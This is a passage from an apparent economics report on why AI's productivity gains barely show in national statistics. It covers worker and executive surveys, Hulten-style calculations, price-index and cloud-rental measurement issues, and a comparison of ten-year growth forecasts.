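All these trials tested older tools. Soto and colleagues report that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months, so the savings on programming are probably larger today. The trials also tend to cover work that suits AI, so they are a poor guide to the average job.

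### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how to add up improvements in different parts of an economy. When markets are competitive and the improvements are small, the rule for tasks is roughly:

national TFP gain = sum over all tasks of (the task's share of total costs × the proportional saving on that task)

Automating a task that accounts for 2% of the economy's costs can free at most 2% of the economy's resources, even if AI does the task at no cost. Oliner and Sichel used the same principle when they weighted productivity growth in chip making by the industry's sales.

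Customer support workers, for example, are just under 2% of American employees, and because they earn less than average, they receive only about 1% of total wages. A worker who solves 15% more problems per hour spends 13% less time on each. If every support centre achieved this, the country would save 0.13% of its labour costs. Labour is about 60% of all costs, so national TFP would rise once, by about 0.08%.

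To make the same calculation for the whole economy, we need to know how much time people spend using AI and how much time it saves them. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) asked American workers both questions for *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. In August 2025, workers used generative AI for 5.7% of all working hours and estimated that it saved them time equal to 1.6% of all working hours. These averages include people who never use it.

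| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent using AI, per 100 hours worked | From the survey | 5.7 hours |
| Time saved | From the survey | 1.6 hours |
| Time those tasks would have taken without AI | 5.7 + 1.6 | 7.3 hours |
| Saving on those tasks | 1.6 ÷ 7.3 | 22% |
| Saving as a share of all working time | 7.3% × 22% | 1.6% |
| National TFP gain | 1.6% × 60% | About 1.0% |

The 22% time saving is close to what the trials found, since completing 26% more tasks in the same time means spending 21% less time on each. The national gain is small mainly because workers use AI for only about 7% of their working time.

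The 1.0% gain also built up over almost three years, since the release of ChatGPT, or about 0.35 percentage points a year, compared with labour productivity growth of 2.2% in 2025. Even 0.35 points may overstate the latest contribution, because growth depends on how fast the savings increase. Workers already reported saving 1.4% of hours in November 2024, and the extra 0.2% of hours saved over the next nine months adds only about 0.15 points a year to TFP growth.

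Bick, Blandin and Deming put the total gain in labour productivity since ChatGPT's release at up to 1.3%, using a slightly different method. On either estimate, the effect in any one year is smaller than that of BLS's correction to hours worked, which changed a single year's growth by 0.7 points. The lack of a clear AI effect in the national figures is therefore consistent with the trials.

Several ten-year forecasts rest on this kind of multiplication, which is less reliable for large changes because it holds each task's share of costs fixed and leaves out new products. The result also depends on which savings are included. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, argues that national estimates differ by a factor of ten partly because some assume everyone else will gain as much as early, highly exposed adopters did on average.

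### Many users, few hours

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a sample of American firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. About 5% had in February 2024. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share at about 18% at the end of 2025. Part of the increase may come from a change in the survey's method late that year, but adoption had already grown by 68% in the 12 months before the change. Official Canadian figures, which Agyekum cites, show a similar rise in the share of businesses using AI, from 6.1% in the second quarter of 2024 to 19.2% two years later.

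Other surveys give much higher numbers. Allen reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found in *Firm Data on AI* that 78% of American firms were using AI at about the same time. Large firms are more likely to use AI, but the Census headline figure counts a two-person plumbing business as much as a bank. The survey of executives in *Firm Data on AI* also asked about a list of technologies that included robotics and image creation, so more firms could answer yes.

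These percentages don't measure how much people use AI. When Yotzov and colleagues asked the executives about their own use in a typical week, 28% said they didn't use it, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours, and 7% for longer. The average was 1.5 hours, and by the summer of 2026 it had risen to 2.1 hours, about 5% of a 40-hour week.

The typical firm also spends little on AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found that the median firm in their sample had 118 employees and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. A firm at both medians would spend about $300 per employee. In a later column, *AI, productivity, and work*, they report that subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at large ones. Most firms are renting general tools and spending relatively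 little on building AI into their own systems.

A small group of firms spends far more on AI than the rest. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that the top 1% of American businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July 2026, over 600 times as much as the typical company, which implies that the typical company spent about $12. An average across all firms can hide large gains at the top spenders, and trials at firms unusually eager to adopt AI can overstate the typical firm's gains.

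Business use of ChatGPT is growing quickly. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), by OpenAI staff and academics working with them, uses the company's own records. The text and code that ChatGPT produced for business customers, measured in tokens, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had signed up by June 2025, it grew fourfold, so much of the growth came from existing customers using ChatGPT more.

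Tokens are a loose measure of work, because a newer model may produce far more text for the same request. But if the share of working hours in which people use AI doubled in a year, from 5.7% to 11.4%, and the saving on each task stayed the same, TFP growth that year would be about one percentage point higher by this arithmetic. That increase would be hard to miss if it lasted.

### Saved time that never becomes output

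The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates assume workers use all the time they save productively. The calculation above makes the same assumption. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may write another one, improve the first, or take a longer lunch. Only the extra report is sure to raise measured output per hour. A better report raises it if customers pay more for it or if the price index adjusts for quality. If only half of the saved time became extra output, the total gain would be 0.5% instead of 1.0%.

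The best evidence on saved time comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of jobs and pay. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, such as accounting, teaching and programming. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time. Yet there was little change in the workers' earnings or recorded hours, or in total employment and pay at their workplaces.

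This doesn't prove that output stayed the same. Employers could have kept the gains as profit, and wages often respond slowly. But a firm whose staff produced much more would normally expand or cut jobs eventually, and the Danish records up to 2024 show neither. The trial of office workers by Dillon and colleagues also suggests little gain in output, since people saved time on email without taking on more work. Both studies predate AI systems that can carry out long tasks largely on their own, which make it easier for a firm to hand over a whole piece of work.

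Many workers say they turn the time AI saves them into more output. In a June 2026 survey by the European Central Bank, 56% of people who used AI at work said they completed more work and 47% said the quality of their work improved, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains*. These self-reports may be unreliable, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up.

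### Checking and bottlenecks

The euro-area workers who saw no increase in their output most often blamed the extra time they spent reviewing what AI produced. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand. With AI, the worker spends a minutes giving instructions and v minutes checking the result. The result is good enough with probability p, and otherwise the worker starts again by hand. The expected time is

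a + v + (1 − p) × T

If workers redo by hand whatever AI gets wrong, AI saves time only when its success rate, p, is greater than (a + v) ÷ T, where a is the time spent writing instructions, v is the time spent checking the result and T is the time the task takes without AI. For an hour-long task that needs five minutes of instructions and that AI gets right 80% of the time, the expected time is 32 minutes if checking takes 15 minutes, a saving of 47%. If checking takes 40 minutes, perhaps because an error would be expensive, the expected time is 57 minutes, a saving of only 5%. The same AI therefore saves a lot of time on drafting an internal email but almost none on some legal work.

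Checking can also fall on someone else. If a junior programmer produces code faster but a senior colleague spends longer reviewing it, a study that measures only the junior's output overstates the company's gain. Chatterji and colleagues find that early-career workers send eight or nine more messages to ChatGPT each week than the average user at the same firm, while managers and executives send fewer than average. Firms where juniors write drafts and seniors check them are the most exposed to this problem.

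Soto and colleagues note that a 10% improvement on one task need not raise a firm's output by the same proportion if the bottleneck lies elsewhere. Suppose a new software feature takes ten days of work, three for coding and seven for meetings, testing and approval. Cutting coding time by 21% saves about 0.6 days, or 6% of the total. Even instant coding would save only 30%. If one security team must approve every release and is already fully booked, faster coding lengthens the queue for approval without increasing the number of releases.

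Something similar could happen across a whole economy. As AI makes a task cheaper, that task may become a smaller share of firms' costs, so each later improvement counts for less in Hulten's formula. Agyekum cites research by Aghion and colleagues showing that automation can raise growth only temporarily if the tasks it can't do become bottlenecks. AI that could do the remaining tasks would weaken this effect.

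### The cost of AI and of changing how people work

The savings in Hulten's formula are what remains after paying for the AI. A typical company spends only about $12 per employee a month on it, but the heaviest spenders pay $7,400, or nearly $89,000 a year, roughly what another employee would cost. These companies lose money on AI unless it nearly doubles what their staff can produce or the spending pays for lasting assets such as new software. In the national accounts, part of the cost is profit for American AI companies, so the country loses less than the customers do.

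Soto and colleagues distinguish the cost of each use of AI from the fixed cost of fitting it into a firm's own systems. A fall in the cost per use does little to reduce the fixed cost, which is hard to observe. More than 40% of the firms that Baslandze and colleagues surveyed had not invested in AI in 2025. Of those that had not, 42% thought the technology was too immature and 36% said their staff were not yet trained to use it.

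*AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports executives saying that most companies have given workers access to AI tools but haven't worked out what to do next. Economists made a similar argument to Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve in November 2026, according to *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (Central Banking, 2026), which describes AI use as "wide but shallow". If they are right, better models alone won't speed up the gains much.

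### What executives say they have gained

Executives can see company-wide effects that a trial of one task misses. Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 89% said AI had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the past three years.

The economists counted a "small" effect as 2.5% and a "large" one as 7.5%, which gave an average gain of 0.29% over the three years, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. The next round, in the summer of 2026, covered nearly 9,000 executives and three more countries, and the estimated gain rose to 0.2 points a year. That is about a tenth of current American productivity growth, and close to the gain implied by workers' time savings if about half of the saved time becomes output.

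The same executives expect much larger gains. In the first round they forecast an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and the Americans about 2.3%. By the summer the average forecast was 0.6% a year. Executives on these panels have predicted their own sales and employment well a year ahead, so their forecasts deserve some weight. But they have no comparable record of predicting the effects of a new technology. And 60% of those in the first round still expected AI to have no effect on productivity.

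Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 American finance chiefs at about the same time as the first round, and estimated AI's effect on productivity in two ways. When asked directly, the finance chiefs said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% on average in 2025 and would raise it by 3.0% in 2026. The economists also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue. By this method, the gain was about 0.6% in 2025 and would be about 1.8% in 2026.

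Baslandze and colleagues think reported gains exceed revenue gains because better work takes time to raise revenue and some improvements in quality don't show up in revenue. Another possibility is that executives, like METR's programmers, overestimate how much AI helps. If the delay explains the gap, revenue should start to catch up with the reported gains within a few years.

Even the lower figure of 0.6% is several times what Yotzov and colleagues found, although the two surveys cover mostly the same months. Baslandze and colleagues' average weights every firm equally, and the industries that reported the largest gains, finance and professional services, are among the best represented in their survey.

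### Firms that do gain

Some studies that compare whole firms find larger effects. *How AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates from data on more than 12,000 firms that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average, with no fall in employment. Medium-sized and large firms gained most. Agyekum cites earlier work by Czarnitzki and colleagues, who found that German firms using AI were more productive, and by Babina and colleagues, who found that firms investing in AI grew faster, mainly through new products.

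As with factories, successful firms are more likely to adopt AI, which makes its effect on them hard to measure. The median listed American company with a ChatGPT Enterprise account had revenue of $2.3 billion in 2024, compared with $210 million for companies without one. Chatterji and colleagues find that the companies using ChatGPT most heavily have higher revenue per employee, but they measured revenue before the use, so the use can't have caused the difference. Once they controlled for other differences between companies, the link was not statistically significant. Aldasoro and colleagues try to remove this selection bias by predicting each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. This is more convincing than a simple comparison, but it assumes that the two groups differ in no other relevant way.

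How firms use AI also seems to matter. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) find in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that firms that use AI more broadly across the business tend to perform better. Of the firms that use AI, 66% use it to help staff with existing tasks, and only 2% report cutting jobs because of it. Employment fell more often where firms had built AI into whole functions such as marketing or accounting. Once the economists accounted for that, use by individual workers made no difference to employment.

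A gain of 4% at adopting firms would still be modest nationally. If those firms produced a third of the economy's output, and none of their gain came at other firms' expense, output per hour would rise by about 1.3%, spread over the years adoption took. Some of the gain probably comes at other firms' expense, as some economists suspected of the gains from computers. Baslandze and colleagues find that gains in revenue per worker are linked most closely to developing better products and reaching customers more effectively, and less to cutting costs. Better products benefit the whole economy, but reaching customers may only move sales from one firm to another.

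## Is AI output being missed by the statistics?

The statistics miss some of what AI produces, mainly because price indexes don't keep up with how fast AI improves. This could lower measured US GDP growth by a few tenths of a percentage point a year, too little to hide a boom. Most AI output is an intermediate input for other firms, and an error in the price of an input mostly changes how measured output is divided among industries rather than the total.

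Each possible error pushes the national growth figures in a particular direction:

| Possible error | GDP growth | Labour productivity growth | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price indexes miss improvements in AI sold to households or abroad | Too low | Too low | Too low |
| Price indexes miss improvements in American AI software that firms buy as investment | Too low | Too low | Little change, because capital growth is too low as well |
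| Price indexes miss improvements in imported servers | No change | No change | Too high, because capital growth is too low |
| Price indexes miss improvements in AI that firms use up as an input | No change | No change | No change overall, but AI users get credit that belongs to AI makers |
| Firms rent AI instead of owning it | No change | No change overall, too low among users | Little change overall, too low among users |
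| Firms rent computing to build lasting assets, and the accounts treat it as a running cost | Too low | Too low | Too low while this spending is rising |
| People use AI for free | Too low | Too low | Too low |
| Statisticians infer the output of services from revenue or cost | Too low if quality improves | Same | Same |

The table leaves out the staff time that firms spend on reorganising, which belongs to the J-curve.

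### How statisticians price software and computers

BLS compares the price of the same computer model from one month to the next. When a new model replaces an old one, BLS has to estimate how much of the price difference reflects better performance. If that estimate is too low, the price index is too high and measured real investment is too low.

Software is harder to price, and BEA uses three methods. It uses BLS's producer price index for ready-made programs. Programs that a firm's own staff write have no selling price, so BEA builds an index largely from programmers' pay, with an adjustment for productivity. It combines these two indexes for custom software, which outside developers write to order.

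AI coding tools could cause the cost-based method to understate software investment. If a bank pays its programmers $10 million to write a program, and a year later AI tools let them write an equivalent one for $6 million, the price of the program has fallen by 40% and real investment hasn't changed. A price index that follows programmers' hourly pay would show no fall in price, so real investment would appear to drop by 40%. BEA's productivity adjustment prevents this only if it captures the productivity gains from the tools.

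Official software price indexes have changed little. In BEA's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, ready-made software was 3.4% cheaper in 2024 than in 2020, although its price rose by 2.3% in 2024. BEA also reports that custom software became 4.8% cheaper over the same four years. AI was still a small part of both categories, so even a collapse in its price would not have moved either index much. But Highfill and colleagues say that no government agency collects prices specifically for AI products, and that better price data could substantially change measured growth, especially for chips and servers.

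Much AI is also sold as part of existing products. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that firms worldwide paid $110 billion in 2025 for AI features in existing software, such as Microsoft's AI assistant in its office programs. That is more than the $72 billion they estimate for AI applications, models, tools and the AI part of cloud computing. If a price index treats the surcharge for these features as inflation, measured real software output is too low. BLS's regressions on product features work best when the features stay the same from year to year, but AI systems often improve in ways that existing lists of features don't cover.

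The OECD's harmonised price indexes don't remove this kind of error, because they assume that the gap between price changes for computers and for other assets is the same in every country as in the United States. If American computers get 10% cheaper while other American assets get 3% more expensive, the gap is 13 points. If other assets in Germany get 2% more expensive, the harmonised price of German computers falls by 11%, whatever the German index shows. Any error in the American index therefore spreads to every country's capital estimates.

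### Errors in the price of an input

When a firm uses AI as an input, its real value added is its real output minus the real quantity of AI it used. In an invented example that values real quantities at first-year prices, an AI company sells $20 million of services to law firms, which sell $1,000 million of legal work to households. A year later the law firms still spend $20 million on AI, but its quality-adjusted price has halved, so they get twice as much. They also produce 3% more legal work.

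| Real value added, in $m | First year | Second year, with the correct AI price | Second year, if the index misses the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Law firms | 980 | 990 | 1,010 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,030 | 1,030 |

GDP grows by 3% with or without the error, because it depends on the quantity of legal work that households buy. The error raises the law firms' measured growth from 1.0% to 3.1% and hides all of the AI company's growth. It distorts industry TFP in the same way, so a comparison of industries would wrongly suggest that the lawyers had found a better way of working.

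The price errors cancel out only if the price index for legal work is right. They also don't cancel for AI sold to final users, such as chatbot subscriptions, but spending on these is tiny. If 2–3% of American households pay about $25 a month, as the bank data suggest, they spend roughly $1 billion a year, or 0.003% of GDP. Even if the price index missed a 90% fall in price, measured GDP growth would be too low by less than 0.01 percentage points.

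### Renting AI through the cloud

Rented computing counts as an intermediate input, so the accounts attribute the capital to the company that owns it, not the one that uses it. Consider a bank with $70 million of value added, of which $10 million is the return on servers it owns. If it sells the servers to a cloud company and rents them back for $10 million a year, its value added falls to $60 million and the cloud company's rises by $10 million. GDP doesn't change, but the bank's value added per hour falls by 14% even though its staff do the same work.

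Bontadini and colleagues treat such rental payments as the return on "shadow capital", the unrecorded AI equipment and software that a firm in effect uses. The bank's recorded capital falls along with its value added, so its measured TFP falls less than its value added per hour. The economists still expect TFP in industries that use AI to look too low while cloud spending is growing quickly.

They also added cloud payments back into the capital income of industries that don't make software, which raised digital capital's share of income there appreciably. This suggests that digital technology has spread further than the official capital data show. But they couldn't separate AI from ordinary cloud storage and computing, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is due to AI.

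When statistics miss price falls, industries that use AI look more productive than they are, while the shift to renting cloud computing makes them look less productive. Accounting may therefore partly explain why recent gains are concentrated in the information sector, but no one knows how large the net error is.

GDP is too low when a firm rents computing to build something that lasts, such as its own version of an AI model. In principle this is investment, but on a bill it looks the same as computing used for daily work. The 2025 SNA helps in some cases by counting dedicated cloud hardware as a firm's own investment if the firm has a long contract for it and bears the risks of running it. Pay-per-use services, which make up most of the cloud AI that firms buy, still count as an intermediate input.

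### Free chatbots and hard-to-measure services

Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, report that OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service in May 2025, out of an estimated 400 million weekly users. National accounts leave out the service the other users get. The paper describes three ways to include it: adding the cost of providing the service to household consumption, asking people in surveys or experiments how much money they would accept to give it up, or using the price of the paid version.

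The paid price probably overstates the value of free use, because free users have chosen not to pay it. Even if 100 million Americans each got $240 a year of value from free chatbots, the missing output would be $24 billion a year, less than 0.1% of GDP. The error in annual growth would be smaller, because that total built up over several years. Some free use also happens at work, where any extra output already appears in the employer's sales.

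In services such as health care, output is hard to count, so statisticians often start from revenue or cost and adjust for prices. If a clinic uses AI to cut its fee for a scan, a good price index falls and real output is measured correctly. If the clinic charges the same fee but catches more tumours, neither revenue nor the price index changes, so the statistics miss the improvement. The problem is worse in public services whose output is valued at cost. A benefits office that uses AI to handle the same claims with 10% fewer staff may appear to produce less. That lowers measured GDP but not headline US productivity, which excludes government.

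These omissions matter for judging how AI affects people's lives. They could become large if AI greatly improves medicine or teaching, but Coyle and Poquiz don't estimate how large they are now.

### Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, try to measure everything the American AI industry produces, including the part that standard GDP nets out as an intermediate input. They work out how many hours the chips ran from the mix of chips installed, the power each type draws, and estimates of how much electricity AI data centres use, then multiply by the hourly rent for each type. For example, if a chip and its share of the cooling draw one kilowatt, a gigawatt-hour powers a million chip-hours, which would cost $2 million at $2 an hour.

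By this method, spending on AI computing was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. These figures include an imputed rent for chips that companies own and use themselves. Data on global chip sales are broadly consistent with them, after allowing for the difference in coverage.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate "AI GDP" from computing by imagining that all AI production takes place on an island, which sells AI services to the human economy and buys electricity and labour from it. They assume half the computing goes to training and research, and half to inference (running finished models to answer requests). They value AI services at 1.5 times the cost of the inference computing. In 2025 the island produced $164 billion of services and invested $110 billion in its models. After subtracting $12 billion for power and $11 billion for labour, its GDP was about $250 billion.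 Data on the split between training and inference are scarce, and the markup and most of the labour cost are rough assumptions too, so the total could be well off.

With prices adjusted for quality, real AI GDP grew by about 2,600% a year in both 2024 and 2025. For each level of performance on standard tests, the economists track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. That price fell by about 97% a year per token, but answers became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the effective price of AI output fell by 94% a year. Training also became cheaper, because the computing needed to reach a given level of performance fell by about two-thirds a year.

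AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion at 2023 prices, more than the whole American economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices, so the figure is a poor measure of how much AI is worth. Korinek and McKelvey calculate, as an upper bound, that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed straight into final output.

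The bound also depends heavily on which prices are used. AI GDP was about 0.35% of US GDP in 2024, so growth of nearly 2,700% adds about 9 points to 2025 GDP growth at 2024 prices. At 2025 prices, the same increase adds less than one point. BEA combines old and new prices by taking the geometric mean of the two results, which gives about 5 points. Updating prices every quarter instead of once a year lowers the result to about 2 points.

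Even 2 points a year is hard to reconcile with what workers report, since the time they said AI saved them by August 2025 implies a total gain of about 1% in nearly three years. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that test scores may not reflect economic value. They do not claim that errors in measuring AI materially affect the headline figures today, but they are concerned about what happens if AI becomes much more useful.

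### Two very different price falls

Bontadini and colleagues find a much slower fall in AI prices. They collected the launch prices of 21 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026 and estimated a trend after leaving out two with unusual prices. The price per token fell by 24.5% a year. Divided by each model's score on a combined index of tests, it fell by 38.5% a year, though the data are consistent with anything from 14% to 56%. Haskel (2026), one of the four economists, gives the fall as 30% on his page *Our AI work*.

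The estimates differ mainly because they track different prices. For example, the best model might cost $10 per million tokens in January. By December, a better one might cost $8, and a small model as good as January's best might cost 60 cents. The price of the best available model would have fallen by 20%, and the price of January's quality by 94%. Bontadini and colleagues track something like the first price, and Korinek and McKelvey track the second. The slower fall applies to a firm that always buys the newest model, and the faster one to a firm that needs only the old quality.

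The adjustment for quality differs too. If a model's score rises from 120 to 150, dividing by the score treats each token as worth 25% more, even if the new model can do jobs that the old one couldn't do at all. That percentage also depends on the index's zero point, which is arbitrary because the index is calibrated so that two particular models score 130 and 150. On the other hand, a large rise in a test score may bring little benefit to a firm whose staff still have to check every answer.

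The choice of price estimate affects measured GDP only where AI is final spending. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI applications, models, tools and AI cloud services make up about 6% of the world software market. If their share of American software investment, which is roughly 2.5% of GDP, were the same, they would be about 0.15% of GDP. If their prices truly fell 38.5% a year but official indexes showed no fall, measured GDP growth would be too low by less than 0.1 percentage points. A 94% fall would raise the error to about half a point. The true error is probably smaller than either figure, because much of this spending is not investment.

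Training could be a larger gap, because it is investment and Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the computing it used equaled about 0.35% of GDP in 2025. If GDP included all of that computing but did not reflect the two-thirds yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given performance, measured GDP growth would be too low by roughly 0.3 percentage points. Correcting this would raise TFP growth by less, because measured capital would also rise.

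Measurement errors can also overstate real investment when prices rise. Carollo and colleagues find that prices have climbed for products that go directly into data centres, such as memory chips. If statisticians mistook part of that increase for better quality, real investment would look too high.

### Lessons from the internet debate

Economists had a similar argument after productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s. Some thought the official figures were missing free internet services and rapid improvements in computers. They had good evidence that such errors happen. Korinek and McKelvey cite Jerry Hausman's finding that the American consumer price index for telecommunications rose about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it was slow to include mobile phones. Later research found that official indexes had also missed much of the fall in chip prices.

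But David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf in 2016, and Chad Syverson in 2017, concluded that measurement errors were too small to explain the productivity slowdown. Mismeasurement also could not account for which countries slowed down and by how much. Korinek and McKelvey accept that conclusion.

They argue that AI may differ from better chips and free websites because it could replace labour. Those technologies helped people work or enjoy their time, so their effect was limited by how many hours people had. If AI can do the work itself, that limit weakens. AI would then compete with workers on price, and rapid growth in its output could start to raise GDP directly.

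Replacing labour also creates a measurement problem. If a household stops paying a translator $100 and pays $1 for an equally good AI translation, it can spend the other $99 on something else. Once it does, its total spending is unchanged, but it has $99 more of other goods. If the price index treats human and AI translation as separate products, it records no fall in the price of translation, so measured real consumption doesn't rise. Coyle and Poquiz describe how such savings could even lower measured output for a time, while people become better off.

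This is a good reason to expect larger errors later, but it doesn't show that they are large now, when only 2% of American firms that use AI say they have cut jobs because of it.

### What the agencies are building

Coyle and Poquiz recommend collecting data on which AI services firms buy, since surveys usually ask only whether a firm uses AI. They also suggest asking workers which tasks they do and how long each takes, and using test results and customer ratings to adjust prices for quality. Task times seem especially useful, because they could reveal gains that don't change a firm's revenue. Technology companies own much of the relevant data, so the plan also depends on agreements to share it.

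Corrado (2025), in *Review of "Making AI Count"*, agrees that the statistics need better price measures and more detail but defends the existing framework. Total factor productivity includes the savings from AI, though it doesn't show how AI lowers a firm's costs. She calls the new AI category in the 2025 SNA "next to useless" because companies now build AI into ordinary products such as search engines and office software. She also wants agencies to collect data by business function, such as marketing or research, to show where AI is changing how firms are organised.

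*Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) calls on agencies to start building satellite accounts for AI. A satellite account rearranges the official figures to show one part of the economy that is spread over many industries. BEA already has one for the digital economy, which it put at 10% of GDP in 2022.

Highfill and colleagues explain how BEA could measure AI production. BEA would choose the relevant products, estimate how much of each is AI, and use its tables of what industries make and buy to calculate value added and employment. Estimating the AI share is the hardest step because it would need outside evidence, such as Nvidia's financial reports or purchased market research. Adding AI categories to government surveys would take many years.

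BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised that the agency would publish experimental estimates of the size of the American AI economy before the end of 2026, covering activities such as data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. These will measure how much producing AI adds to GDP, not whether firms that buy AI have become more productive.

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) is at an earlier stage. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, lists the products the ONS considers relevant to AI and the problems it still has to solve, including which country an AI asset belongs to. The OECD working paper *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* gives a method for estimating AI investment in European Union countries. The method multiplies national-accounts figures by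 the estimated AI share of each category, based on patents, university courses and the workforce.

One American source of data on AI investment may get worse. The Census Bureau planned to remove questions about capital spending on software from its annual business survey, starting with survey year 2025, according to FAI's *Comments on revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*, which objects to the change. The survey's main questions on AI would still show how many firms use it, but not how much they invest in software that contains it.

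## What does this imply for forecasts of economic transformation?

Today's productivity figures can't show whether AI will add a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth or a full point. They are strong evidence against explosive growth being already under way. But most people who expect very fast growth think it will start later, so ordinary growth in 2026 is compatible with their forecasts.

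### The main projections

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in 2024, calculating that AI would raise TFP by 0.66% in total over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got 6.8%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists the inputs behind both results.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or in policy, and 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in prediction tournaments. The respondents answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before most of this year's AI models came out. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths to 2030 but doesn't say how likely each one is. The paper was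 written for the research institute of Anthropic, which sells AI.

Jones and Tonetti look further ahead in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) and Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quote two of their results, which are very far apart.

| Projection | Horizon | Measure | Result | Key assumption |
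|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | TFP growth | +0.07 points a year | AI takes on under 5% of work |
| Aghion and Bunel | 10 years | TFP growth | +0.68 points a year | AI takes on 30% of work |
| OECD, for the G7 countries most exposed to AI | 10 years | Labour productivity growth | +0.4 to 1.3 points a year | Result depends on how fast firms adopt AI |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Long run, no date | Labour productivity growth | +1 point a year in the US, +0.3 in Europe | AI keeps making software and other intangible capital cheaper |
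| Goldman Sachs | About 10 years | Labour productivity growth | +1.5 points a year | Firms adopt AI widely |
| Congressional Budget Office | 2025–29 | TFP growth from all causes | 0.8% a year | Growth stays near its recent pace |
| White House budget office | 2025–29 | GDP growth from all causes | 2.8% a year | The president's policies take effect |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues | 2025–29 | GDP growth from all causes | 2.5% a year | New technology spreads slowly |
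| Same economists, if AI advances rapidly | 2045–49 | GDP growth from all causes | 3.5% a year | AI beats people at most tasks by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2030 | GDP level | 1.6% higher | AI does 4% of tasks |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 2030 | GDP level | 8.3% higher | AI does 12% of tasks |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2030 | GDP level | 32% higher, growing 15% a year | AI does nearly a third of tasks |
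| Jones and Tonetti, slower case | 2040 | GDP level | 4% higher | Tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest case | 2040 | GDP growth | 13% a year | Every task improves as fast as computer chips have |

The rows use different measures. When TFP rises, firms add capital, so labour productivity rises by more. According to Bontadini and colleagues, Acemoglu's estimate is equivalent to 0.12 percentage points of annual labour productivity growth, and the highest estimate in the research they cite is 3.5 points. GDP forecasts also include growth in hours worked and other growth unrelated to AI.

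Official forecasters expect little change in the near term. Of nine GDP forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–29, eight lie between 1.9% and 2.1% a year, and only the White House expects more. Goldman Sachs is among the eight, although two of its economists estimated in 2023 that AI could add about 1.5 points a year to productivity growth. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which American policymakers often consult, projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

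### Why the estimates are so far apart

Acemoglu, and Aghion and Bunel, multiply four numbers together, as in the calculation from Hulten's theorem:

TFP gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those that firms hand to AI × saving on each × labour's share of costs

Korinek and colleagues use a fuller model, but the same multiplication comes close to its results. The inputs are:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
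|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those that firms hand to AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving on each | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

(Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so multiplying the rounded percentages gives less than their totals.)

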